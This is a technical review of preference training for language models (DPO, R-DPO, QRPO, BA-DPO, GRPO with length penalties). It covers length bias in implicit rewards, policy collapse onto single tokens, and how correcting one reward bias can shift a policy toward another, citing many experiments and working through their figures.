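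The drop in win rate is also weak evidence of errors in the learned reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search does much worse than sampling from the optimal policy, even though the values that guide the search are exactly right. In one case, the search discards the right first token at any width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), where H is the answer's length in tokens (512 beams for a 20-token answer). Even if beam search exposes a fault in the policy, the length correlation concerns answers sampled at temperature 1, where runaway copies may be rare.

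### Answers that never end

The unseen answers also include strings that never end. Malladi (2024) argues in the blog post *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that these strings matter even though no model can produce one. A language model may put a tiny probability on each of many unending strings, and together these can make up a large share of the total probability.

Suppose a model stops after its first token with probability 1/4, after its second with probability 1/9, after its third with probability 1/16, and so on. It has some chance of stopping at every point, yet it never stops with probability 1/2. An answer can go on forever only if the chance of stopping keeps shrinking towards zero. If that chance always stays above some fixed positive level, however low, the answer is certain to end.

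Malladi also finds a gap in the derivation of DPO. If answers can be arbitrarily long, the sum Z(x) in the closed-form solution may be infinite. It is finite if answers have a maximum length, or if reward decreases suitably with length.

It doesn't take much to make Z(x) infinite. Suppose the reference model stops at each token with probability 1/40, so its answers average 40 tokens, and suppose the true reward rises by c for every token. Then Z(x) is finite only if

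c < −β log(1 − 1/40), or about 0.025β.

At β = 0.1, the limit is a reward of 0.0025 per token. At that limit, an answer 40 tokens longer than its rival has a reward 0.1 higher, so under Bradley-Terry people prefer it 52.5% of the time. If the preference for length is any stronger, the optimal policy that DPO is supposed to find does not exist. This problem does not show up in the training loss, because Z(x) cancels out of it.

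Below the limit, the optimal policy exists, but its answers can be much longer than the reference model's. The table uses a reward of 0.00127 per token, which means people prefer an answer 40 tokens longer only 51.3% of the time.

| β | Average length of the optimal policy's answers, in tokens |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 40 |
| 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 80 |
| 0.05 | No optimal policy exists |

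Park and colleagues found this same order, with longer answers at smaller β, and a barely detectable preference for length is enough to produce it. However, such a preference would explain the growth in length better than it would explain the correlation between length and reward. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's answer lengths have a standard deviation of about 80 tokens, and a difference of that size changes the reward by about 0.1. If everything else in the reward varies with a standard deviation of 1, length explains only 1% of the variance.

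The calculation also assumes that people's preference for longer answers never levels off and that training reaches the exact optimum. Neither is realistic for one pass through 92,000 pairs, and Malladi offers no experiment on unending strings. Their probability would be hard to measure, because when sampling cuts answers off at 512 tokens, an answer that would have stopped at token 600 looks the same as one that would never have stopped.

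## Policies that collapse

Unending strings are an extreme case of probability shifting away from the answers in the data. A more common sign of this shift is that the preferred answers become less likely during DPO training. This often does little harm, but in some runs the model ends up unable to write coherent text.

### How both answers can become less likely

Suppose a preferred and a rejected answer both start with a log-probability of −100, and training with β = 0.1 lowers them to −110 and −150. Their implicit rewards are then −1 and −5. The margin has grown from 0 to 4 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the policy is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer.

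*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model, trained on 100 pairs from HH. The table gives average log-probabilities for whole answers.

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Training doesn't normally make a thousand passes over 100 pairs, but the probability of preferred answers starts to fall much earlier. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch continued to become less likely in each of the next three.

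When DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer, it can also lower that of the preferred answer, because all answers share the neural network's weights and two answers to one prompt often share words and phrasing. With only one pair and a separate adjustable score for every answer, the same loss would make the preferred answer more likely at every step.

DPO does not inevitably lower the preferred answer's likelihood, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier work as concluding that it does, based on the non-negativity of KL divergence. The average log ratio has to fall over answers sampled from the reference model, but preferred answers are selected, so they needn't follow that average. Additional loss terms can also keep their likelihood from falling. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a length-normalized version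 of DPO with a supervised term left the preferred answers' reward within about 0.07 of zero, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −14.2.

### A moderate fall and a breakdown

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three effects that occur in sequence. First, the likelihood of the rejected answer drops sharply. Training then mostly suppresses rejected answers instead of promoting preferred ones. Finally, probability spreads to answers outside the data.

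They demonstrate this with a small network that has four prompts and ten possible answers. Four answers are preferred, four are rejected, and two never appear in the preference data. The first eight each start with a probability of 0.12. During DPO training, the preferred answers first become more likely, and the best answer to a prompt peaks at about 0.6. With longer training, the preferred answers become less likely and the two unseen answers more likely. The network sees the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, so the experiment exaggerates what happens in ordinary training, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

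Yan and colleagues' mathematical explanation is weaker than their demonstration. It relies on the formula behind LD-DPO. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability goes to infinity, while the derivative with respect to the preferred answer's probability goes to zero. As with LD-DPO, this contrast disappears when the derivatives are taken with respect to log-probabilities instead. Yan and colleagues find much the same in their appendix, where the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale for both answers. They maintain that the three effects still matter over whole sequences.

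As in the decision tree, a very large margin has to come mainly from a fall in the rejected answer's probability. Shared tokens and weights can then explain why the preferred answer's probability falls too.

Yan and colleagues also trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on school and competition maths problems. They varied the source of the preferred and rejected answers. In the table, "Baichuan" means the 33B model, which supplied answers for both model sizes. The scores are the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

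| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Likelihoods fell most slowly when both answers came from Baichuan, and the models trained on those answers improved the most. A moderate fall can therefore accompany better answers. In the Pythia runs, too, win rates rose at first as likelihoods fell, then declined.

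The speed of the fall doesn't predict the score very well, though. The 33B model did almost as well when neither answer came from Baichuan, and with about 3,000 test problems, the 0.9-point difference could be chance. The training statistics also don't show whether the lost probability went to better answers or to nonsense.

### Rewards with no upper limit

DPO gives the policy no finite margin at which to stop when every label for a pair favors the same answer. If nine out of ten annotators prefer one answer, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry margin is log 9, or about 2.2. If only one annotator compared the two answers, the recorded preference is 100%, and the best-fitting margin is infinite. Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair.

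*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that if no answer occurs in more than one pair and the policy can set each answer's probability separately, every policy that minimizes the loss gives the rejected answers zero probability, whatever the value of β. The preferred answers need only keep a probability above zero, however small. β does affect how quickly training approaches such a policy.

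Real training stops long before that. As the margin grows, each pair has less influence on the updates, so further growth takes more and more steps. In the GPT-2 run, the gap widened by 42 nats over the first 100 epochs and by only 75 over the next 900. The margin at which a pair's influence becomes negligible differs enormously between losses.

### A shift that the ranking loss barely registers

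In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained models that became very good at ranking answers while losing the ability to write them. Unlike DPO, their main loss scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model.

They first used 5,383 prompts about driving, each with four responses ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. After 504 updates, Llama 2 7B picked the best response in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists and ordered more than 94% of pairs correctly. But 89% of the probability the model had taken away from its earlier predictions had gone to a single meaningless token, "textt". Nearly every answer it wrote consisted of that token repeated.

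When the training was repeated on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 of them collapsed within six times the original number of updates. Twelve converged on one token, while Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B mostly cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Llama 3.2 3B did not collapse over the full period. Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 2B did not collapse either, but they received only half as much training.

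The cause lies in the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes a score for every possible next token. Li and colleagues compared these hidden states before and after training and found that the change was largely a single shift, in nearly the same direction at every position, for every prompt, and for both preferred and rejected answers. If this shift raises a particular token's score enough relative to the others, the model writes that token instead of what it would otherwise have written.

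A ranking loss depends only on differences between answers, so a change that affects all answers alike barely alters it. Li and colleagues measured this by adding the learned shift to the original models' hidden states. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

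Two interventions are convincing evidence that the shift causes the collapse. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model made the copy repeat the token on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model's token scores cut the share of degenerate answers from 100% to zero on 60 prompts. The model wrote normal text again, but not in the required answer format, which it had never learned.

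### Why ordinary DPO didn't collapse

Li and colleagues also compared several losses by training Llama 2 7B on pairs from UltraFeedback. The second column below gives the margin per token at which a pair almost stops influencing training. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities and a target margin but no reference model. Wins are the percentage of prompts on which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trained model's answer higher than the base model's.

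| Loss and amount of training | Stopping margin (nats per token) | Degenerate answers | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, three times as long | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1, three times as long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

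DPO produced the same kind of shift, but it was much smaller and didn't strongly favour any token. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller shift to the stopping margin. DPO sums log ratios over the whole answer, and these answers average 182 tokens, so a tiny difference per token is enough to satisfy the loss. The reference model doesn't explain the smaller shift, since adding one to the per-token loss made almost no difference. The runs show a risk in preference training, but not that DPO at its usual settings collapses in this way.

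A policy can also break down without repeating itself. After the shorter run, SimPO's win rate was low and its answers had turned into strings of unrelated words, which a test for repetition doesn't detect.

### Good ranking, poor answers

In a different set of 17 Llama 2 7B runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers. The rank correlation between accuracy on those pairs and win rate was −0.78 when Skywork-Reward-V2 judged the answers and −0.79 with a second reward model.

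The runs behind this correlation used different losses and fall into two groups. Six beat the base model on more than half of the prompts, all with ranking accuracies of 63 to 66%. The other 11 won at most 26% of the time and had accuracies of 67 to 76%. Within those 11, the rank correlation computed from the published, rounded values is only about −0.3. The strong overall correlation comes largely from the difference between gentle and aggressive training, so it is weak evidence that, for a given loss, further gains in accuracy make the answers worse.

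Penalizing the shift prevented the collapse. Li and colleagues excluded the shift from part of the loss and added penalties on its size, on how strongly it favours any one token, or on both. On the driving data, four models that would otherwise have collapsed stayed usable with up to three times the original training. No token received more than 20% of the displaced probability, and the one that received the most was an ordinary token such as a full stop. Pairwise ranking accuracy stayed between 94 and 96%.

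These runs also included a supervised loss on the preferred answer, which seems to account for most of the win rate on UltraFeedback. The supervised loss alone gave a win rate of 64%, and adding the penalties gave 65%. Without the supervised loss, hiding the shift and penalizing how strongly it favoured any token gave only 17%, so preventing one-token collapse is evidently not enough to produce good answers.

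With six times the original amount of training, the penalties sometimes only replaced one problem with another. In the OLMo models, combining the penalties ended the collapse onto one token, but about half of the displaced probability went to punctuation and premature end markers. This could well shorten the answers, but Li and colleagues don't report answer lengths or any correlation between reward and length. Their measure of degeneration includes abnormal length, but they give no separate figures for it.

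### From a shared shift to a length correlation

How a shared shift would affect the length correlation is therefore a matter of inference. Suppose it changes the log-probability of every token in the dataset answers by the same amount c. Pairs of equal length keep their margins, as they do under any constant change per token, while in other pairs DPO's margin changes by

βc(T_w − T_l),

where T_w and T_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Across single answers of different lengths, the shift adds a slope of βc per token to the implicit reward. The per-token loss in *ECHO* averages this effect away even when the lengths differ. DPO doesn't, so it has at least some resistance to a shared shift when its pairs are unequal.

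This may help explain a result that the stopping margin alone does not. Li and colleagues also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which raises the stopping margin to about 92 nats per token, more than twice the margin for the per-token loss whose policy collapsed. But the shift never became strong enough to make one token the most likely. For two answers that differ in length by 100 tokens, a shift of −15 nats per token would change the difference between their log ratios by 1,500 nats, which would affect the summed loss even at this β. Training with DPO at a very small β on pairs of exactly equal length would test this explanation.

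At the usual settings, the slope of reward against length should be slight for dataset answers. The DPO run lowers their log-probabilities by about 0.009 nats per token, so with β at 0.1, an extra 100 tokens would lower the reward by about 0.09, which is easy to miss on a scatter plot.

The correlation should reverse sign on the policy's own answers, because the policy more often generates the tokens that the shift made more likely, so summed log ratios grow with length and longer answers get higher rewards. Full collapse might weaken the correlation again. Once a token has appeared many times in a row, the reference model probably also assigns it a high probability, so each further repetition adds little reward. And if every answer runs to the length limit, lengths no longer vary and the correlation can't be measured.

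### Answers that shrink

DPO can also make answers much shorter. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) wanted a small Chinese model (0.6 billion parameters) to sound less formulaic and more like speech when writing essays of about 300 characters. A language model judged 382 pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped, and Qian kept the 307 pairs on which both verdicts agreed.

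The judge preferred the shorter answer in 68% of the agreed pairs. DPO on 240 of these pairs reduced the median output length from 237 characters to 75. Qian calls this length collapse, though a low median doesn't by itself show that the policy had settled on a narrow set of poor outputs.

Training on 90 pairs whose answers differed by at most 30 characters also shortened the output. Qian attributes this to colloquial writing's tendency to be brief, which a model learns along with the style. The pairs may also have favored brevity, since the judge picked the shorter answer 62% of the time when lengths were this close. Another possible reason, suggested by the expression for the margin, is that nearly equal lengths remove most of the loss's resistance to a drift in length, as well as most of the incentive to write less.

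To fix this, Qian added a supervised loss on the preferred answer, with weight w. Yan and colleagues had proposed the same kind of term because it keeps raising the preferred answer's likelihood after DPO's gradient has shrunk. The answers got longer, but the text and table in Qian's paper differ on how much.

| Training | Median characters in the text | Median characters in the table |
|---|---|---|
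| Before DPO | not given | 237 |
| DPO, 240 pairs | 75 | 75 |
| DPO, near-matched pairs | 170 | 121 |
| DPO with supervised loss, w = 0.3 | 246 | 173 |
| DPO with supervised loss, w = 0.1 | 213 | 156 |

Qian doesn't explain why the figures in the text and the table differ. The table's are safer to use because its caption describes them as direct measurements on the same 32 prompts and generation settings. According to the text, the supervised loss restored at least 90% of the original length, but in the table the answers were still about a third shorter than the originals at w = 0.1 and a quarter shorter at w = 0.3, where the spoken style had disappeared. The table also lists an earlier run on 89 pairs without the supervised loss, whose median of 151 characters was only slightly below the repaired model's 156.

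At w = 0.1, the judge still preferred the new model's answers in 77% of 24 comparisons, counting ties as half a win. But the same judge model had labelled the training pairs, so its bias toward short answers may have raised that figure. The runs show that length can change in the direction the judge prefers. Qian didn't measure the correlation between implicit reward and length, so it is unknown whether the policy's implicit reward would now favour the shorter answers among those it writes.

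## Length penalties and other objectives

Qian added a supervised loss because DPO had made the answers too short. Most corrections instead address answers that are too long. Park and colleagues proposed the first such correction for DPO, R-DPO, in the same study that found the length correlation. R-DPO shortens answers but apparently leaves much of the correlation in place.

### How R-DPO changes the loss

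R-DPO starts from the RLHF objective and charges the policy for every token:

E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens and α is the charge per token. The derivation then runs as it does for DPO. The best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x),

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α|y| + β log Z(x).

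Annotators chose according to r and knew nothing of the charge, so r goes into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) cancels as before, and the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(Δ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where Δ is DPO's usual margin.

The length penalty keeps the direction of each pair's gradient the same as in DPO but changes its weight from σ(−Δ) to σ(−Δ − α(|y_w| − |y_l|)). Suppose the preferred answer has 120 tokens, the rejected one has 70, and α is 0.01. The extra term is 0.5, so at the start of training the pair's weight is 0.38 instead of 0.50. If the 70-token answer had been preferred, the weight would be 0.62. Park and colleagues compare this to giving each pair its own learning rate.

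By the same derivation, the implicit reward β log[π/π_ref] now estimates r − α|y|, up to a constant for each prompt. The penalty therefore lowers the slope of reward against length by α, making it zero only if α matches people's own preference for length. With a larger α, the slope should turn negative on the training data, as it did in Pythia under a strong penalty.

The length penalties used on Pythia were much larger than the labels' preference for length. If people's reward rises by a small amount c per token, preferred answers should be longer than rejected ones by about cs²/2 tokens on average, where s is the standard deviation of the length difference within a pair. If the two lengths in a pair are independent, c is about 0.0007 for HH and 0.015 for TL;DR. Park and colleagues used penalties of 0.01 and 0.05 to bring lengths back towards those of the fine-tuned starting model, and the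 answers still grew slightly. This arithmetic is rough, but it suggests that the labels' preference alone probably doesn't explain the growth in length.

(For TL;DR, the paper gives the two penalties as 0.02 and 0.05 in one place and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another. At 0.5 the extra term would be around 10 for a typical pair, enough to drown out everything else in the label, so the smaller values are probably right.)

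### Win rates with the penalty

At a fixed β, the penalty made answers much shorter. Win rates rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Keeping win rates steady with shorter answers is a good result because the judge favours long ones.

The larger gains come from a comparison at matched length. The penalized low-β policies that matched the length of plain DPO with β at 0.5 had win rates close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. This comparison shows how good a policy can be at a given length, but it changes β as well as the penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the reference model.

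The two-epoch runs on HH give a fairer comparison because β was 0.1 both with and without the penalty. The penalized run kept improving after plain DPO had peaked. It ended with a higher win rate, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues give α as 0.1 for this run, which is ten times the largest value in their main HH comparison and may be another error.

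On Phi-2 the penalty had very little effect. The average answer on MT-Bench went from 276 tokens to 269, and the average score from 6.48 to 6.50. All of the shortening came in the second turn of the conversations, while first-turn answers got three tokens longer.

Shorter answers are not necessarily more accurate either. In the U-Haul dialogue, R-DPO used about 40 words where plain DPO used 120, and GPT-4 preferred R-DPO's answer to the one in the dataset. But R-DPO's answer included an apparently invented rule that renting a truck requires at least 2.5 years of driving experience.

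### What remains of the correlation

Park and colleagues' range of 30 to 46% for the policies' own answers includes penalized runs. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports more specifically that, in the same experiments, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in 11 of 12 penalized settings.

The count is right, since two datasets, three values of β and two penalties make 12 settings. The ranges are also compatible, because Park and colleagues' 30 to 46% covers only the six runs with β at 0.1, four of them penalized. If only one of the 12 settings lies outside 19 to 37%, at least three of those four must lie between 30 and 37%, and the 46% must come from either a run without a penalty or the exception. The values below 30% must come from runs with β at 0.05 or 0.5. Park and colleagues show those runs only as scatter plots in an appendix and describe the pattern as similar, so the 19%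 can't be checked against their text.

Even a drop in R² from 46% to the twenties would be weak evidence that the reward had become less sensitive to length, because a penalty also makes lengths vary less, and this alone lowers R². If the slope and the scatter around the fitted line stay the same while the standard deviation of length shrinks by a third, an R² of 46% becomes 27%.

The token-sum account predicts this outcome. A penalty that restores the original lengths flattens the length part of the log ratio, but the content part still tends to grow with each token of the policy's own answers. In the earlier example, where the policy's lengths never changed and their standard deviation was 40% of the mean, an R² of 19 to 37% requires a divergence of only 3 to 7 nats.

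The penalty did not remove over-optimization either. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR with and without it, and in both cases win rates fell once KL divergence became large. They suspect that the penalty might make over-optimization worse. At low divergence, the penalized policies did worse than plain DPO but had higher win rates after a correction for length. They take these results as evidence that a policy can exploit features other than length.

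This seems to conflict with the steady improvement on HH, which Park and colleagues offered as a sign that length exploitation causes DPO's early peak. The two results may be compatible, because the penalized HH run ended at a much lower divergence than the plain run and perhaps never reached the point where win rates start to fall.

### Learning from scores instead of preferences

R-DPO adds a length penalty to the loss. Another option is to change the policy's training signal. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compared four methods that obtained their training signal from the same reward model, ArmoRM, which its developers had trained to counteract length bias.

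DPO and SimPO used only ArmoRM's ranking of the two answers in each pair. REBEL also used the size of the gap between their scores, by fitting the difference in implicit rewards to the difference in scores with squared error. QRPO, which Matrenok and colleagues propose, does not use pairs and instead fits each answer's implicit reward to a separate target.

Fitting single answers normally requires Z(x), which is impractical to compute. QRPO avoids this by replacing an answer's score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. Quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like, so Z has a simple formula:

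Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

The loss is then

L = (q − β log Z − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²,

where q is the quantile. With β at 0.1, the target for a top-scoring answer is ten times its probability under the reference model, and the target for a median answer is about a fifteenth. Unlike DPO's margin for a pair with a single label, these targets are finite.

To measure length bias, Matrenok and colleagues plotted the implicit reward of each policy's own answers against length, as Park and colleagues had done. They improved on that method by measuring each length relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that calls for a long answer no longer counts as evidence of bias.

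The table covers the best Llama 8B policy from each method on Magpie-Air, a synthetic instruction dataset. The last two columns give win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Training signal | Reward rises with length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Which answer scored higher | Yes | 53.7% | 47.7% |
| SimPO | Which answer scored higher | Yes, about as steeply | 49.6% | 49.2% |
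| REBEL | Difference in scores | Much less | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| QRPO | Quantile of one score | Much less | 56.5% | 50.6% |

Training with SimPO produced shorter answers than the other methods did, but the implicit reward rose with length as steeply as it did with DPO. SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length during training, whereas Matrenok and colleagues computed the implicit reward after training as the usual sum of log ratios. If a policy has drifted, that sum can grow with length even though the training loss never used it.

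QRPO shows the reverse combination. Correcting for length lowers its win rate by about six points, as much as it lowers DPO's, which suggests that QRPO's answers were also long. On UltraFeedback the drop was larger, from 65.6% to 49.8%. A policy can evidently write long answers while its implicit reward shows little preference for the longer ones among them.

Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that REBEL and QRPO benefit from ArmoRM's resistance to length bias, and that DPO and SimPO lose this benefit when they convert scores into preferences. Discarding the size of the score difference can't by itself create a length bias, because if the difference is unrelated to length, so is the label that records which score was higher. The binary label constrains the policy less than the score difference does, and the bias must come from how training selects among the policies the label allows.

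The form of the loss could also explain the different correlations. REBEL and QRPO both use squared error with finite targets, while DPO and SimPO always reward a larger margin, though by less and less as it grows. IPO would help separate the two explanations because it uses squared error on binary preferences, but Matrenok and colleagues did not test it. They also tuned each method separately and compared only the best configuration of each, so the four policies may have ended up at quite different distances from the reference model. In that case, the token-sum account would predict different correlations regardless of the training signal. That account would be harder to defend if QRPO and REBEL had drifted as far as DPO.

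### Estimating the annotators' bias

R-DPO is sensitive to α, which the developer must choose. When *BA-DPO* applied R-DPO to MultiPref with α at 0.02, the small model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's 289. The paper therefore used 0.005 for its main comparison. R-DPO is sensitive partly because α multiplies a token count, so the same value has a larger effect on datasets with longer answers.

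The method that *BA-DPO* proposes learns the size of the correction during training. It assumes that annotator k reacts to a perceived reward, r(x, y) + θₖδ(y), where δ is 1 if the answer has some declared attribute and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is that annotator's bias. For length, an answer has the attribute if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair. The loss is

L = −log σ(Δ + θₖ(δ_w − δ_l)).

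This loss has the same form as R-DPO's, with θₖ in place of α and a yes-or-no attribute in place of the token count. One version learns a single θ for all annotators, and another learns a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. On MultiPref, the learned value was about 0.8 for the small model. With that value, a pair's weight at the start of training is 0.31 if the longer answer won and 0.69 if the shorter one did. R-DPO with α at 0.005 has the same effect on a pair whose answers differ by 160 tokens.

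The labels can't determine how much of the preference for length is bias. If all annotators were slightly more biased towards long answers and long answers were correspondingly worse, every choice would be just as likely. *BA-DPO* proves that its bias parameters add no other ambiguity, provided enough annotators judged the same pairs. In practice, the starting point determines how much is attributed to bias. Training begins at the reference model with θ at zero, and in these runs the bias parameter absorbed most of the shared preference before the policy did. A developer who thinks the reference model's answers are too long or too short has to specify another target.

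| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Held-out gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B model | Held-out gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | not applicable | 310 | not applicable |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO had added, while R-DPO removed 77 to 89%. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, made the small model's answers longer than DPO did, contrary to most of Lu and colleagues' results. For the 8B model, the difference between SamPO and DPO was within the margin of error.

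The held-out gap is positive under DPO, meaning the implicit reward predicts annotators' choices better when one answer is much longer than the other. This suggests that the reward has learned the annotators' preference for longer answers.

*BA-DPO* interprets R-DPO's negative gap as a reversed bias, but an unbiased reward can also have a negative gap, because the gap measures agreement with biased labels. Suppose that one answer in every pair is better by 1 point of reward, and that annotators add 1 point to the longer answer when the lengths differ. They choose the better answer 73% of the time when the lengths are similar, 88% when it is longer, and 50% when it is shorter. A reward that tracks quality perfectly and ignores length always picks the better answer, so it would agree with annotators on 73% of pairs with similar lengths. On pairs with different lengths, it would agree with them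 69% of the time if the better answer is equally often the longer and the shorter. Its gap would be −0.04.

This is almost exactly R-DPO's gap, and a bias of 1 is close to the strength of the length preference in MultiPref's labels. The match is partly luck, since real pairs differ in quality by varying amounts and longer answers may be better more often. But a gap of −0.04 is compatible with a neutral reward, and a gap of zero may mean that some length bias remains. Counting how often the implicit reward ranks the longer answer higher would measure length bias more directly.

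The gap also concerns answers in the dataset. *BA-DPO*'s main results do not include a regression of reward on length for the policies' own answers, but they give the KL divergence per token. For the small model, it is 0.033 nats with either DPO or BA-DPO, or about 13 nats per answer for DPO and 11 for BA-DPO. If the standard deviation of length is again 40% of the mean, the worked example predicts an R² of 50% for DPO and 47% for BA-DPO, so BA-DPO would hardly change the correlation on the policy's own answers.

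### Why a fixed test set can't certify a correction

A correction may also push the policy from one bias to another. In the run where R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens, 70% of them used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% in the reference model. *Reward Bias Substitution* names this kind of failure in its title and argues that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot rule it out.

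A length correction is fitted to a different set of answers from the ones the policy writes. Suppose a developer fits a reward model's scores to several features of the test answers, such as length and expressed confidence, and subtracts the length term. By construction, the corrected reward no longer depends on length in those answers. But how a policy trained on that reward behaves depends on how the features correlate in its own answers.

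This example is simpler than the paper's proof. A reward model gives 1 point for each unit of length and 1 for each unit of confidence, both measured in standard deviations. True quality falls by 1 for each unit of length and by 3 for each unit of confidence. The reference model's answers follow a normal distribution, and β is 1. The correction removes the length term from the reward, which always lowers the optimal policy's average length by 1. The correction's effect on average confidence depends on the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's answers.

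| Correlation between length and confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −0.2 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The correction succeeds in the first row. In the second, it helps overall but also makes the policy more confident. In the third, the harm from the added confidence outweighs the benefit of the shorter answers. All three rows have the same reward model, correction and test set, so every score computed on that test set is the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves a stronger result that includes a fourth reference model, which leads to overcorrection. In that case, quality falls even though no other bias changes. The result holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

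R-DPO on Pythia fits this pattern, because the dataset answers gave no hint of the correlation that remained on the policies' own.

An experiment with separate reward models shows that pooling prompts can also hide a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* applied a published length correction to five reward models and had each choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones that compete with each other, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and most of the correlations were now negative. Most regressions of DPO's implicit reward pool prompts in the same way.

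### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

The paper's main demonstration of substitution uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization) rather than DPO. GRPO is an online reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Each answer's score was its reward from an explicit reward model minus λ points for every 100 tokens. The policy was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with four training runs for each value of λ.

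| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Training without a penalty changed accuracy and confidence little, so the penalty appears to have caused the changes at λ = 8. *Reward Bias Substitution* attributes them to reduced hedging. Models write more when they are unsure, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty encourages the policy to drop its caveats.

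However, confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. The loss of accuracy therefore accounts for about four fifths of the increase in the gap, and more confident wording doesn't obviously explain that loss. The penalty may have harmed free-form answers in some other way, perhaps by discouraging the model from working through a question before answering. That would be closer to overcorrection, with a small rise in confidence. The experiment also did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence for the penalized policies' answers.

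To tell these outcomes apart, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends sampling answers from policies trained with and without the correction, then comparing their true quality and their average length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The paper proves that this test is enough if the developer can measure true quality and has listed every bias that matters. It surveys 30 published corrections, including R-DPO, and finds none with enough reported results to pass the test.

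However, the proposed comparison uses averages and does not measure how implicit reward relates to length. An R-DPO policy that produced shorter and better answers, with no change in confidence or sycophancy, would count as a success even if length still explained a third of the variance in its implicit reward.
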